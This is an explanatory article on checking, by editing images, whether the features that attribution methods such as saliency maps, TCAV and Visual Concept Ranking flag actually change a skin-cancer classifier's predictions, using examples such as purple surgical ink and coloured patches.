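# Testing whether the image features an explanation flags change a skin-cancer classifier's predictions

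## Skin-cancer classifiers, attributions and interventions

A skin-cancer classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph of a mark on the skin (a lesion) and returns a score for how likely the lesion is to be malignant. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable values, and nobody can tell by looking at those values which parts of the photograph produced the score. Attribution methods try to estimate how much a pixel, a region or a visual feature contributed to the score. Each such estimate is called an attribution. An attribution might be, for example, that purple ink beside a mole raised the score.

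Such a statement can be wrong. One way to check it is an intervention, which means changing only the ink in the picture, running the classifier again and comparing the scores. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this by drawing purple dots on computer-generated skin that had no lesion.

### Images and scores

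Two kinds of photograph are common. A clinical photograph is an ordinary close-up of the skin, and a dermoscopic image is taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying device that makes structures below the surface visible. Müller, Wolber and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative and complementary diagnostic value of dermatoscopy and clinical close-up photography*, showed 283 readers both kinds of image for 1,567 lesions. The readers' sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions they caught, was 85.0% with the dermoscopic image alone and 74.2% with the close-up alone. Their specificity, the share of benign lesions they correctly called benign, was lower with dermoscopy (66.8%) than with the close-up (71.9%). The two kinds of image evidently carry different information, so a finding about a classifier of dermoscopic images may not hold for a classifier of clinical photographs. Janizek and colleagues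 worked with clinical photographs.

The classifier outputs a malignancy score. Several of the commercial systems reviewed in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) return a number between 0 and 1 and flag the lesion at 0.5 or above. Researchers report such scores on three scales, and the choice of scale matters.

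Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a probability of 0.80. The odds are 0.80 to 0.20, or 4, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, 1.39. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of 0.80, −0.22. An edit to the image that raises the probability to 0.90 increases it by 0.10, the logit by 0.81 and the log-probability by 0.12. If the same edit raises another image's probability from 0.02 to 0.04, the probability increases by only 0.02, but the logit increases by 0.71 and the log-probability by 0.69. The edit's effect is therefore five times as large on the first image when measured in probability, but almost six times as large on the second when measured in log-probability.

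The scale depends partly on the type of classifier. A network trained only on skin images usually has fixed outputs, either one for each diagnosis or a single one for "malignant". Older systems of this type are mostly convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image in successive layers.

A large multimodal model, by contrast, takes text and images together and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A researcher can use it as a classifier even if it was not built for dermatology. The researcher supplies a photograph and an unfinished sentence such as "Based on the image, this lesion is", then reads the probability the model assigns to "malignant" as the next word. The prompt is called zero-shot if it contains no other photographs, and in-context if it first shows some labelled examples.

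Janizek and colleagues turned those word probabilities into a malignancy score in two ways, each used in different experiments. The first compares two rival words and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The second takes the log-probability of "malignant" alone, averaged over its tokens if the word has several. This second score can rise when an edit makes both words more likely without favouring either diagnosis. For example, if an edit raises "malignant" from 0.02 to 0.04 and "benign" from 0.03 to 0.06, the log-probability of "malignant" rises by 0.69, but its share of the two words' combined probability stays at 0.40.

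### Accuracy against dermatologists

The specialised systems are now quite good. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (2026), by Julien Anriot and colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology*, compared three of them with 652 physicians at choosing among nine diagnoses, using 1,117 cases chosen to include rare and difficult lesions. Physicians averaged 65.9%, and a first-generation convolutional network scored 56.7%. PanDerm, a newer and more general dermatology model, scored 72.2% from dermoscopic images alone. That was better than readers with less than three years of experience, but below the 74.2% scored by experts with more than ten.

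A second version of PanDerm, which also received clinical photographs and patient data, did worse, at 66.3%. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, quotes the investigators' probable explanation: the clinical photographs in the test were more distant and cluttered than the close-ups in PanDerm's training data. (This version is "multimodal" because it takes several kinds of input. It does not complete sentences.)

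The ranking changes on the simpler choice between benign and malignant. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82 for the image-only PanDerm, against 0.65 for the human readers. The model's specificity was 94%, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%. It therefore led by correctly identifying benign lesions, and still missed roughly three in ten malignant ones. Expert dermatologists had the best sensitivity.

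The review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues also suggests that AI systems and dermatologists perform roughly equally well. Across 11 prospective studies of melanoma, AI systems had a pooled sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.2% for dermatologists. The reviewers rated most of the studies at high risk of bias, largely because doctors had already picked out the lesions as suspicious. Both papers covered specialised systems, so their results provide little evidence about a general-purpose multimodal model that is asked to complete a sentence.

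Anriot's readers were mostly French, and the patients were largely of European origin, with few darker skin types. Dermatology datasets usually record skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light) to type VI (dark). According to *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions* (2026), Thomas B. Fitzpatrick developed the scale in 1975 to classify skin by its colour and its reaction to sun, and it relies on self-report or a dermatologist's judgement. Researchers now use it as a stand-in for skin tone, though it measures tone badly.

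Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, measured the skin colour of volunteers across all six Fitzpatrick types and found that the Fitzpatrick categories separated the colours less well than either of two rival scales. Assigning types from photographs adds further error. When the study's crowd annotators assigned Fitzpatrick types from dermoscopic images, their labels matched the type that dermatologists had determined in person only 55.8% of the time. Agreement was highest for type VI (79.6%) and type I (74.2%), but was 46.3% for type II.

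Janizek and colleagues compare Fitzpatrick types I and II, taken together, with types V and VI. This avoids the ambiguous middle of the scale, though a type II label assigned from a photograph is still unreliable. They also asked an image generator for skin of a named Fitzpatrick type. Generated skin has no reaction to sunlight, so the label describes the colour that the generator associates with the words.

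### Pixel maps and concept scores

The accuracy figures don't show what a classifier's score depends on. Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with blue or purple ink before a biopsy, so in an archive of clinical photographs ink may turn up more often beside cancers than beside harmless moles. A classifier trained on that archive can gain accuracy by giving inked images a higher score. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. Ink is evidence that a doctor was worried, so it is missing when no doctor has suspected the lesion, which is when a patient would most want an independent opinion. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in a classifier with European approval as a medical device.

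Attribution methods used to find shortcuts fall into two broad families. The older family scores each pixel or region and displays the scores as an image called a saliency map. If the map is right, the bright areas are the ones that produced the classifier's output. A map can highlight an ink mark in the corner of a photograph, but it cannot show whether the mark's purple color, round shape or sharp edge matters. It is also of little use for features without a specific location, such as the picture's overall brightness.

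The other family of methods scores named concepts. The researcher collects the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute from an image) and fits a direction in them, called a concept activation vector, that tracks a concept such as "ink marking". The researcher then measures how the output responds to small movements along that direction. A concept score can represent "purple" or "on the neck", which a map cannot, but it doesn't show where in the image the concept appears. The concept's name may also not fit. Janizek and colleagues found that the vector for "tattoo" responded most strongly to photographs with surgical ink. In their tests on artificial images, concept scores also did poorly at distinguishing left from right and top from bottom, which maps do well.

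### The interventional effect

Both families produce claims about a trained model, and to test a claim one needs a definition of what would make it true. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, supply one, borrowed from the statistics of clinical trials. The interventional effect of a feature is

E[output | do(feature present)] − E[output | do(feature absent)]

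where E stands for the average over a set of images. The "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody has put the feature into every image, or taken it out of every image, and has changed nothing else. Without the "do", the formula would compare the images that happened to have the feature with those that happened not to.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these two comparisons can differ. An archive holds 100 photographs. Ink appears on 45 of the 50 malignant lesions and on 5 of the 50 benign ones. Classifier A has learned to use only the lesion. Classifier B uses the lesion too, but adds 0.20 to its score whenever ink is present.

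| Photographs | Number | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ink | 45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Malignant, no ink | 5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Benign, ink | 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Benign, no ink | 45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the unaltered archive, A gives inked photographs an average score of 0.82 and the others 0.18, a difference of 0.64. For B the averages are 0.84 and 0.16, a difference of 0.68. An auditor who looked only at these differences would conclude that both classifiers depend on ink by about the same amount. If the auditor instead puts ink on all 100 photographs and then removes it from all 100, A's average is 0.50 both times, so the interventional effect is zero. B's average falls from 0.60 to 0.40, an effect of 0.20.

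The 0.64 reflects the correlation between ink and cancer in the archive. If each row had 25 photographs, the plain difference between inked and uninked photographs would equal the interventional effect for both classifiers. Janizek and colleagues rely on this in their tests on artificial images, where they build a balanced set and compare averages.

Real networks can behave like classifier A. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Given enough data, the network learned to classify the bars without using colour, and switching a bar from red to green did not change its prediction. TCAV, a widely used concept score, still gave colour 1.0, the highest possible score.

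Under this definition, a feature's effect depends on how the feature is changed. Goyal and colleagues contrast pasting a fixed picture of a car into a street scene with the natural process by which cars come to be in photographs, and the two may affect a classifier differently. Similarly, adding purple discs with a drawing program is a different intervention from marking the skin with a surgeon's pen. It must also be possible to change the feature alone, which is plausible for ink but much less so for a lesion's location on the scalp.

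*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts a more general objection to interventions from the statisticians Aas, Jullum and Løland, who argued that breaking the link between correlated features forces the model to score inputs that never occur in real data. Dotted skin with no lesion is arguably such an input. The objection matters if the aim is to predict how often a classifier will err in a clinic, but much less if the aim is to find out whether purple dots affect its output at all, because an unrealistic image can still show that.

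### The model and the disease

This dispute involves two causal questions that people often confuse. One is whether the feature changes the model's output, and the other is whether the feature has anything to do with the disease.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that an attribution can reflect correlations in the data instead of what the model uses. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. They then explained its predictions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the input features. The interventional version of the method gave body mass index no credit. The version that accounts for correlations in the data gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with features the model did use.

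Chen and colleagues found that the interventional version did better in one application and the version that accounts for correlations did better in another. In a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the interventional version. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the version that accounts for correlations recovered more of the 40. A biologist looking for genes to test has little interest in which of several correlated genes a particular model uses.

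An auditor of a skin-cancer classifier is in a position closer to the loan applicant's, because the audit concerns what changes the model's score. If adding ink to an image raises the malignancy score, the score depends on ink, even though ink neither causes melanoma nor results from it. If smoothing an irregular border leaves the score unchanged, the classifier is not using the border in those images, although irregular borders are still a warning sign.

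Ink is an easier case than body site because its medical relevance is already known. Janizek and colleagues found that one multimodal model gave "malignant" a lower probability for pictures of faces and necks than for plain skin, and they treat this as a bias that could lead to missed cancers. They may well be right, but we can't determine from edited photographs whether a lesion on the face is more or less likely to be malignant than one on the back, which has to be checked against biopsy records.

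## Why an attribution needs an experimental check

Editing photographs and running the classifier again takes effort, but it is necessary because attributions do not reliably give the interventional effect. They fail in several ways, and the failures are hard to notice because a wrong attribution usually looks as sensible as a right one.

### Maps that barely depend on the classifier

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise everyday objects, with random numbers, block by block, starting from the output end. After each step they recomputed the map for the same picture. Once all the weights are random, the network can't recognise anything, so a map that explains its learned behaviour should have changed completely.

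The maps changed for the plain gradient method, which scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in that pixel would alter the output. They also changed for Grad-CAM, which computes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation computes almost the same gradient as the plain method but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed nearly the same however many layers were random.

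They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. When the weights were randomised, the signs of its scores became scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test picture stayed visible, so a person who only looked at the map could have taken it for a genuine explanation.

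This seems to happen because some of these methods act as edge detectors. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network with a single 3×3 filter, in which the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are switched on. In an area of even colour, the same units are on everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient changes too, even if the filter is random.

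This matters for skin images because the border of a pigmented lesion on plain skin is often the strongest edge in the photograph. A map that finds edges will trace the lesion whatever the classifier has learned, which a dermatologist may well find reassuring. The same map will also highlight the edges of an ink mark or a ruler, and cause alarm whether or not the classifier uses them.

The randomisation test is less decisive than it looked in 2018. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also showed why a good map may change only partly. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't respond to it whatever the upper layers do, so the map should be dark there both before and after the upper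 layers are randomised. When they blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the output fell, Guided Backpropagation even beat the plain gradient.

The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images. So failing the test is a reason to doubt a map, but passing it is weak evidence that the map is right.

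Randomised networks are still useful for narrower questions. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) used them in an audit of mammogram classifiers. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so Jaheen tested whether saliency maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts. On 1,345 views with a malignant lesion, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the lesion in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of the others.

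A figure such as 44% means little without a chance level. A peak placed at random will sometimes hit the lesion, more often if the lesion is large or the breast is small. Jaheen calculated the chance hit rate for every view and found that random peaks would hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance could not explain the gap. Jaheen then replaced every learned weight with a random one. If the images alone produced the gap, maps from these random networks should also have shown it, but they did not.

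Much of the gap came from the kinds of cancer in each group. Lesions in dense breasts were more often clusters of calcium specks, which the maps located poorly. Adjusting for such differences removed 81% of the Grad-CAM gap on a second measure, the ratio of saliency inside the lesion to saliency outside it. The classifiers also seem to have contributed to the gap. Jaheen filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue, recorded the drop in the malignancy score, and subtracted the average drop from filling in same-shaped areas elsewhere in the breast. The resulting difference was smaller in dense breasts by 0.34 on the logit scale (0.24 after adjustment), which suggests that the classifiers relied less on those lesions. The maps alone could not have shown this, because a map can miss a lesion either because the map is inaccurate or because the classifier doesn't use the lesion. The audit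 covers one collection of digitised films, so the size of the effect may differ in modern mammograms.

### Planted signals

An attribution is easiest to check when researchers have deliberately built a fault into the classifier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this for three tasks in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022): estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling dog breeds apart. In the bone-age task, for example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-ray of every child who had not reached puberty. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag.

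Even in this study of attributions, the researchers edited images to establish whether each network had picked up the signal. They added the tag to images that lacked it and that the network had not classed as pre-puberty, then counted how many switched to pre-puberty. A network counted as relying on a signal if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

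They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0. All the images used for these scores contained the tag.

| Method | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
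| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but also when the network ignored it. In the dog task, the normal network's gradient map resembled the ideal tag map slightly more than the faulty network's did. An auditor who saw a bright tag would have had little basis for deciding which network they were examining.

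The concept score TCAV did better on false alarms, but the researchers had to supply the tag as a concept. When they left it out, the scores for the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks. Similarly, the saliency maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong on images without a tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown signals. Its evaluation compares explanations from faulty and clean networks. This is a fair way to measure how much information an explanation carries, but a hospital auditor rarely has a clean version of the classifier for comparison.

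Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. When participants were not warned about possible spurious signals, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. When they were warned, only the group that saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2. The group that saw saliency maps still gave it a median of 3, even though they knew what to look for.

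### Where, but not what

Suppose three classifiers all raise their scores when someone draws purple dots beside a lesion. The first responds to purple, the second to round shapes, and the third to any dark mark on pale skin. A saliency map gives each pixel only one number, so the three maps will look alike. Redrawing the dots in dark green would lower only the first classifier's score, and replacing them with purple squares would lower only the second's.

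Some attribution methods do edit the image. An occlusion map, which Jaheen also used, records how far the score falls when a small blurred window covers each part of the image in turn. But blurring a dot removes both its colour and its outline, so the map can't show whether the score depends on the colour, the outline or both.

Maps also do poorly with features that have no clear location, such as lighting. Body site is only slightly easier to map. A map might highlight an ear, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the ear as a sign that the lesion is on the head or just detected a curved edge. Asymmetry is a relation between two halves of a lesion, so it isn't located in either half. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, examined twelve features of skin images and counted only one that corresponds to a region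 of the image.

In the planted-signal study, Adebayo and colleagues knew that the blur in the images was there and that it covered the background but not the object. The saliency methods still did not reliably show that the faulty networks depended on it. TCAV also failed to detect this dependence, even though blur was one of the concepts it tested.

### Features that travel with the cause

For these reasons, Reimers and colleagues avoided saliency maps and used a statistical test to find out whether classifiers of dermoscopic images use the features that dermatologists score under the ABCD rule. These features are asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (small patterns such as streaks and globules). For each image, they recorded a feature X, the classifier's prediction Ŷ and the true diagnosis Y. They then tested whether X and Ŷ are still related when Y is held fixed.

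Holding the diagnosis constant matters because melanomas tend to be asymmetric, so any accurate classifier will give asymmetric lesions higher scores on average, even if it judges them by something else. If scores still vary with asymmetry among melanomas alone, the diagnosis can't be the reason, and Reimers and colleagues infer that the classifier uses asymmetry.

In the simplest test, they subtract the average for the diagnosis from both X and Ŷ and correlate what is left. They then shuffle the values a thousand times and call the relation significant if the real correlation exceeds 99% of the shuffled ones. Because this test detects only straight-line relations, they add two that can detect curved ones, and they conclude that a classifier uses a feature if at least two of the three tests find a significant relation.

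They applied the tests to two published designs. They trained nine networks of the first design to detect melanoma and six to detect seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The second design was an ensemble with eight outputs, one for each diagnosis. Together, the two designs provided 23 classifiers or outputs.

| Feature | Melanoma networks (9) | Keratosis networks (6) | Ensemble outputs (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
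| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

The counts are more mixed than the claim in the paper's abstract that the models use asymmetry and border but not colour. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the ensemble uses asymmetry for none of its eight outputs, although one of the three tests was positive for five of them. Its melanoma output depends on colour according to all three tests. "Colour" here means only how many of six listed colours appear in the lesion, so a network could respond strongly to blue-grey and still show no dependence on that count.

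The most worrying finding is that 22 of the 23 classifiers and outputs appeared to use coloured patches. Photographs from a study of moles in children often show these large patches next to the lesion, and every photograph with a patch shows a benign lesion.

However, the test holds only the diagnosis fixed, so the inference assumes that the feature does not vary with another feature that the classifier uses. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that real features overlap in this way. For instance, the length of a lesion's border also carries information about its area.

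In an invented set of 200 photographs of benign lesions, 100 are of children and 100 are of adults. Patches appear in 80 of the children's photographs and in none of the adults'. A classifier ignores patches but responds to the look of young skin, giving every child a score of 0.05 and every adult 0.25. The photographs with patches therefore average 0.05, while those without average 0.22 because only 20 of them are of children. Since all 200 lesions have the same diagnosis, a test conditional on diagnosis would wrongly indicate that the classifier uses patches, even though pasting a patch onto every photograph would not change its scores.

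Something similar must be happening with age, which appeared to matter for 20 of the 23 classifiers. They never received the patient's age, so they can only have used visible features that go with it, such as body hair, an example Reimers and colleagues give. For patches, we don't know how much of the dependence is due to the patches themselves and how much to the patients being children.

The researchers also ran the tests on four features that should be almost useless to the classifiers, including the lesion's orientation and the digit a handwriting classifier assigned to its outline. Only 2 of 92 results were positive, so the method rarely gives false positives on such features. But none of the four is likely to correlate strongly with something the classifiers use, so this check provides little evidence about the children's skin problem.

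An intervention avoids that problem because a photograph fully determines the score of a classifier that receives no other input. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that the input always causes the prediction, whereas it rarely makes sense to treat the input as a cause of the true label. For example, a photograph does not cause melanoma. Researchers in a drug trial can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, so they randomise to balance out unseen differences between patients. An auditor, however, can run the same photograph with and without the patch. If the edit changed nothing else, no hidden difference could explain a change in the score.

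Bjøru and colleagues build their explanations on the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding a feature would produce a given prediction in cases where both are absent. The check that Adebayo and colleagues used on their planted tags estimates the same quantity.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large and popular class of attribution methods can't guarantee explanations that need no experimental check. The class includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values. These methods are *complete*, meaning that the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output for this image and its output for a baseline such as a black image. They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up separate contributions from its features,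 each feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's output responds to moderate changes in one feature of a given image. The auditor may use any rule at all, provided that it looks only at the attribution. Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of catching a model that responds, and specificity its chance of clearing a model that does not, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

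specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flagging 70% of models at random gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. In the worst case, then, using the attribution is no better than guessing.

The proof keeps a model's behaviour near the image fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value. Suppose a classifier has a single feature, the brightness of an ink mark, which is 0.6 in the photograph and 0 in the black baseline. By completeness, the attribution must equal the score at 0.6 minus the score at 0. One classifier's score climbs from 0.2 to 0.7 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.3, then stays flat. Its attribution is 0.5, yet moderate changes to the ink in the photograph have no effect. Another classifier's score falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over the same range, then climbs steadily, reaching 0.5 again at a brightness of 0.6. Its attribution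 is zero, yet brightening the ink from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the score by 0.1. In both cases, the attribution correctly measures the effect of turning the ink black, but not the effect of smaller changes to its brightness.

The theorem holds only if the baseline lies outside the range of changes the auditor cares about and the possible models include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do. It does not cover methods that lack either property, such as the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes. Most importantly, the theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data.

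The researchers trained ten networks on each of three standard image collections, varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions could predict which pixels mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Simpler methods, the gradient and its relatives, were also close to chance on images, but sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the trained models can be quite simple. Single pixels are a harsh test, since an auditor cares about larger features such as ink marks. Still, the experiment gives no sign that training the network makes these methods reliable on images. A more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), presents a proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

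Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a positive result. Running the model on enough altered inputs does answer the question, if there is a limit L on how fast its output can change. To find out whether a change of up to δ in one feature can move the output by ε, n runs at random values succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary independently, and for the ten pixels of a watermark they put it at roughly 20,000. An auditor who already suspects ink can avoid most of that cost. The ink pixels change together, in one specified way, and each photograph needs one run before the edit and one after. The answer then holds for that edit only.

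### What attributions are good for

Attributions have the advantage of taking little work to produce. A gradient map scores every pixel in one backward pass through the network, and a concept method can rank a long list of named concepts on the same set of photographs. Testing 50 features on 500 photographs by intervention requires making 25,000 edited images and checking that each edit worked as intended.

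Attributions have also led people to faults worth investigating. Before Reimers and colleagues ran their tests, Rieger and colleagues had seen saliency maps highlight the coloured patches. Other researchers had found maps in which skin classifiers seemed to depend on the background instead of the lesion. *CAMEO* (2026) reported that a measurement ruler dominated the maps of a classifier for skin conditions. A map might highlight a ruler because of its sharp edges, whether or not the classifier uses it, but the ruler is an obvious thing to test next.

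Researchers sometimes check an attribution map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and seeing whether the output falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points out that the result depends on choices such as what replaces the deleted pixels. The check can support the map as a whole, but it doesn't show which property of the deleted region mattered.

It makes sense to propose features with methods that need little compute, and to test by editing only those that pass an initial screen. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. It takes real examples that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label contradicts it, and measures how often the classifier predicts the label associated with the cue. It then compares that rate with the rate in a control group without the cue. The system generates altered texts, which takes more compute, only for cues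 that pass this screen.

This could work for skin too. In the ink example from the previous section, only classifier B gave benign lesions a higher score when ink was present, so a screen of the benign photographs would identify B before anyone had edited an image. The screen would not help with the coloured patches, because every photograph with a patch shows a benign lesion. The archive has no cancers with patches to compare, so an auditor who wants to know how a classifier would score one has to create the image.

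## How Visual Concept Ranking flags a feature

Janizek and colleagues came to suspect purple ink by using Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), a concept method they developed. VCR ranks a long list of words by how sensitive the model's "malignant" score is to each word's direction in the activations. They used it to look for the cause of an odd result the same Stanford group had published earlier.

### Examples that helped one group and hurt another

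In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) studied how labelled examples in a prompt affect a multimodal model's predictions for different groups of patients. For skin, they used Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), which contains clinical photographs of biopsied lesions. They took 208 photographs of Fitzpatrick types I and II and 207 of types V and VI, set 104 of these aside for testing, and drew the examples from the rest.

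With more examples in the prompt, GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) improved on dark skin and got worse on light skin, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or equal numbers of both. A quarter of the examples were malignant, as in the test set, so a misleading rate of cancer in the prompt can't explain the change. Examples from varied patients had been expected to reduce bias, because retraining older networks on more diverse images had done so.

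The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of "malignant" calls that are correct). F1 is unstable in a test this small, because each group has only about 13 malignant lesions. A model that detects 8 of the 13 and wrongly labels ten benign lesions malignant has an F1 of 0.52, and detecting one more malignant lesion raises it to 0.56. In their reply to the conference's reviewers, Xu and colleagues acknowledged that small samples could affect this result more than their other results. They ran each experiment three times and did not systematically vary the wording of the prompt.

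F1 can also rise just because a model labels more lesions malignant. In a group of 13 malignant and 39 benign lesions, a model that labels every lesion malignant has an F1 of 0.40 but is right only 25% of the time. A model that labels only three lesions malignant, two of them correctly, has a lower F1 of 0.25 but is right 77% of the time. GPT-4o became more likely to label dark-skin lesions malignant when given balanced examples. It then predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often on dark skin, whereas with no examples it treated the two groups almost alike. The examples may therefore have changed how often GPT-4o predicts malignancy more than how well it distinguishes malignant from benign lesions.

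Xu and colleagues did not explain the cause, since OpenAI offers GPT-4o only as a service and outsiders can't inspect its activations. Janizek and colleagues therefore turned to OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model whose weights are public. It showed the same pattern, with F1 rising on dark skin and falling on light skin as they added examples. The two models may do this for different reasons, and researchers can use VCR only on OpenFlamingo.

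### From a word list to a ranking

VCR starts with a list of words and a probe set, the photographs on which the auditor will run the method. An image-text model such as OpenCLIP, which its developers trained to match pictures with captions, turns every photograph and every word into a vector. The score of word k for photograph i is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

Yᵢₖ = φ(photo i) · φ(word k) / ( |φ(photo i)| |φ(word k)| )

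Visual Concept Ranking does not require anyone to label the photographs, which is its main practical difference from TCAV. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a concept score, together with concept activation vectors. For TCAV, a person first collects pictures that show the concept (about 30 in some of the paper's experiments). A linear classifier then learns to separate the activations for those pictures from the activations for random ones.

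In VCR, the auditor next runs the probe set through the model under audit and records its activations, a list of numbers aᵢ for each photograph. In their benchmarks, Janizek and colleagues took these from the last block of the network. Ridge regression then finds the weights that best predict a word's scores from the activations:

vₖ = the v that minimises Σᵢ (Yᵢₖ − aᵢ · v)² + λ|v|²

The term λ|v|² penalises large weights. Without it, many sets of weights would fit perfectly, because the layer has far more activations than the probe set has photographs. The fitted weights vₖ are the concept activation vector for the word.

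The last step measures how the log-probability of "malignant" responds when the activations move a tiny distance ε along that vector:

Sₖ(i) = limit as ε → 0 of [ log p("malignant" | aᵢ + εvₖ) − log p("malignant" | aᵢ) ] / ε

This directional derivative equals the dot product of vₖ with the gradient of the log-probability. VCR averages it over the photographs, with a weight for each word that depends on how much the word's scores vary. A positive average means moving towards the word makes "malignant" more likely. TCAV keeps only the share of photographs with a positive derivative, so unlike VCR, it discards the size of the derivative.

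Adding words barely increases the running time, because Visual Concept Ranking computes each photograph's gradient once and reuses it for every word. A run on 328 DDI photographs took 60 to 90 seconds with a single graphics card. Going from 500 words to 20,000 added only 8 seconds.

Among 20,000 words, some will get high scores by luck. Janizek and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure on bootstrap samples, which are new probe sets of the same size drawn at random from the original photographs, with repeats allowed. For each word, they use a t-test to compare the average score across these samples with zero. They then apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of words, giving 0.000005 for a list of 10,000.

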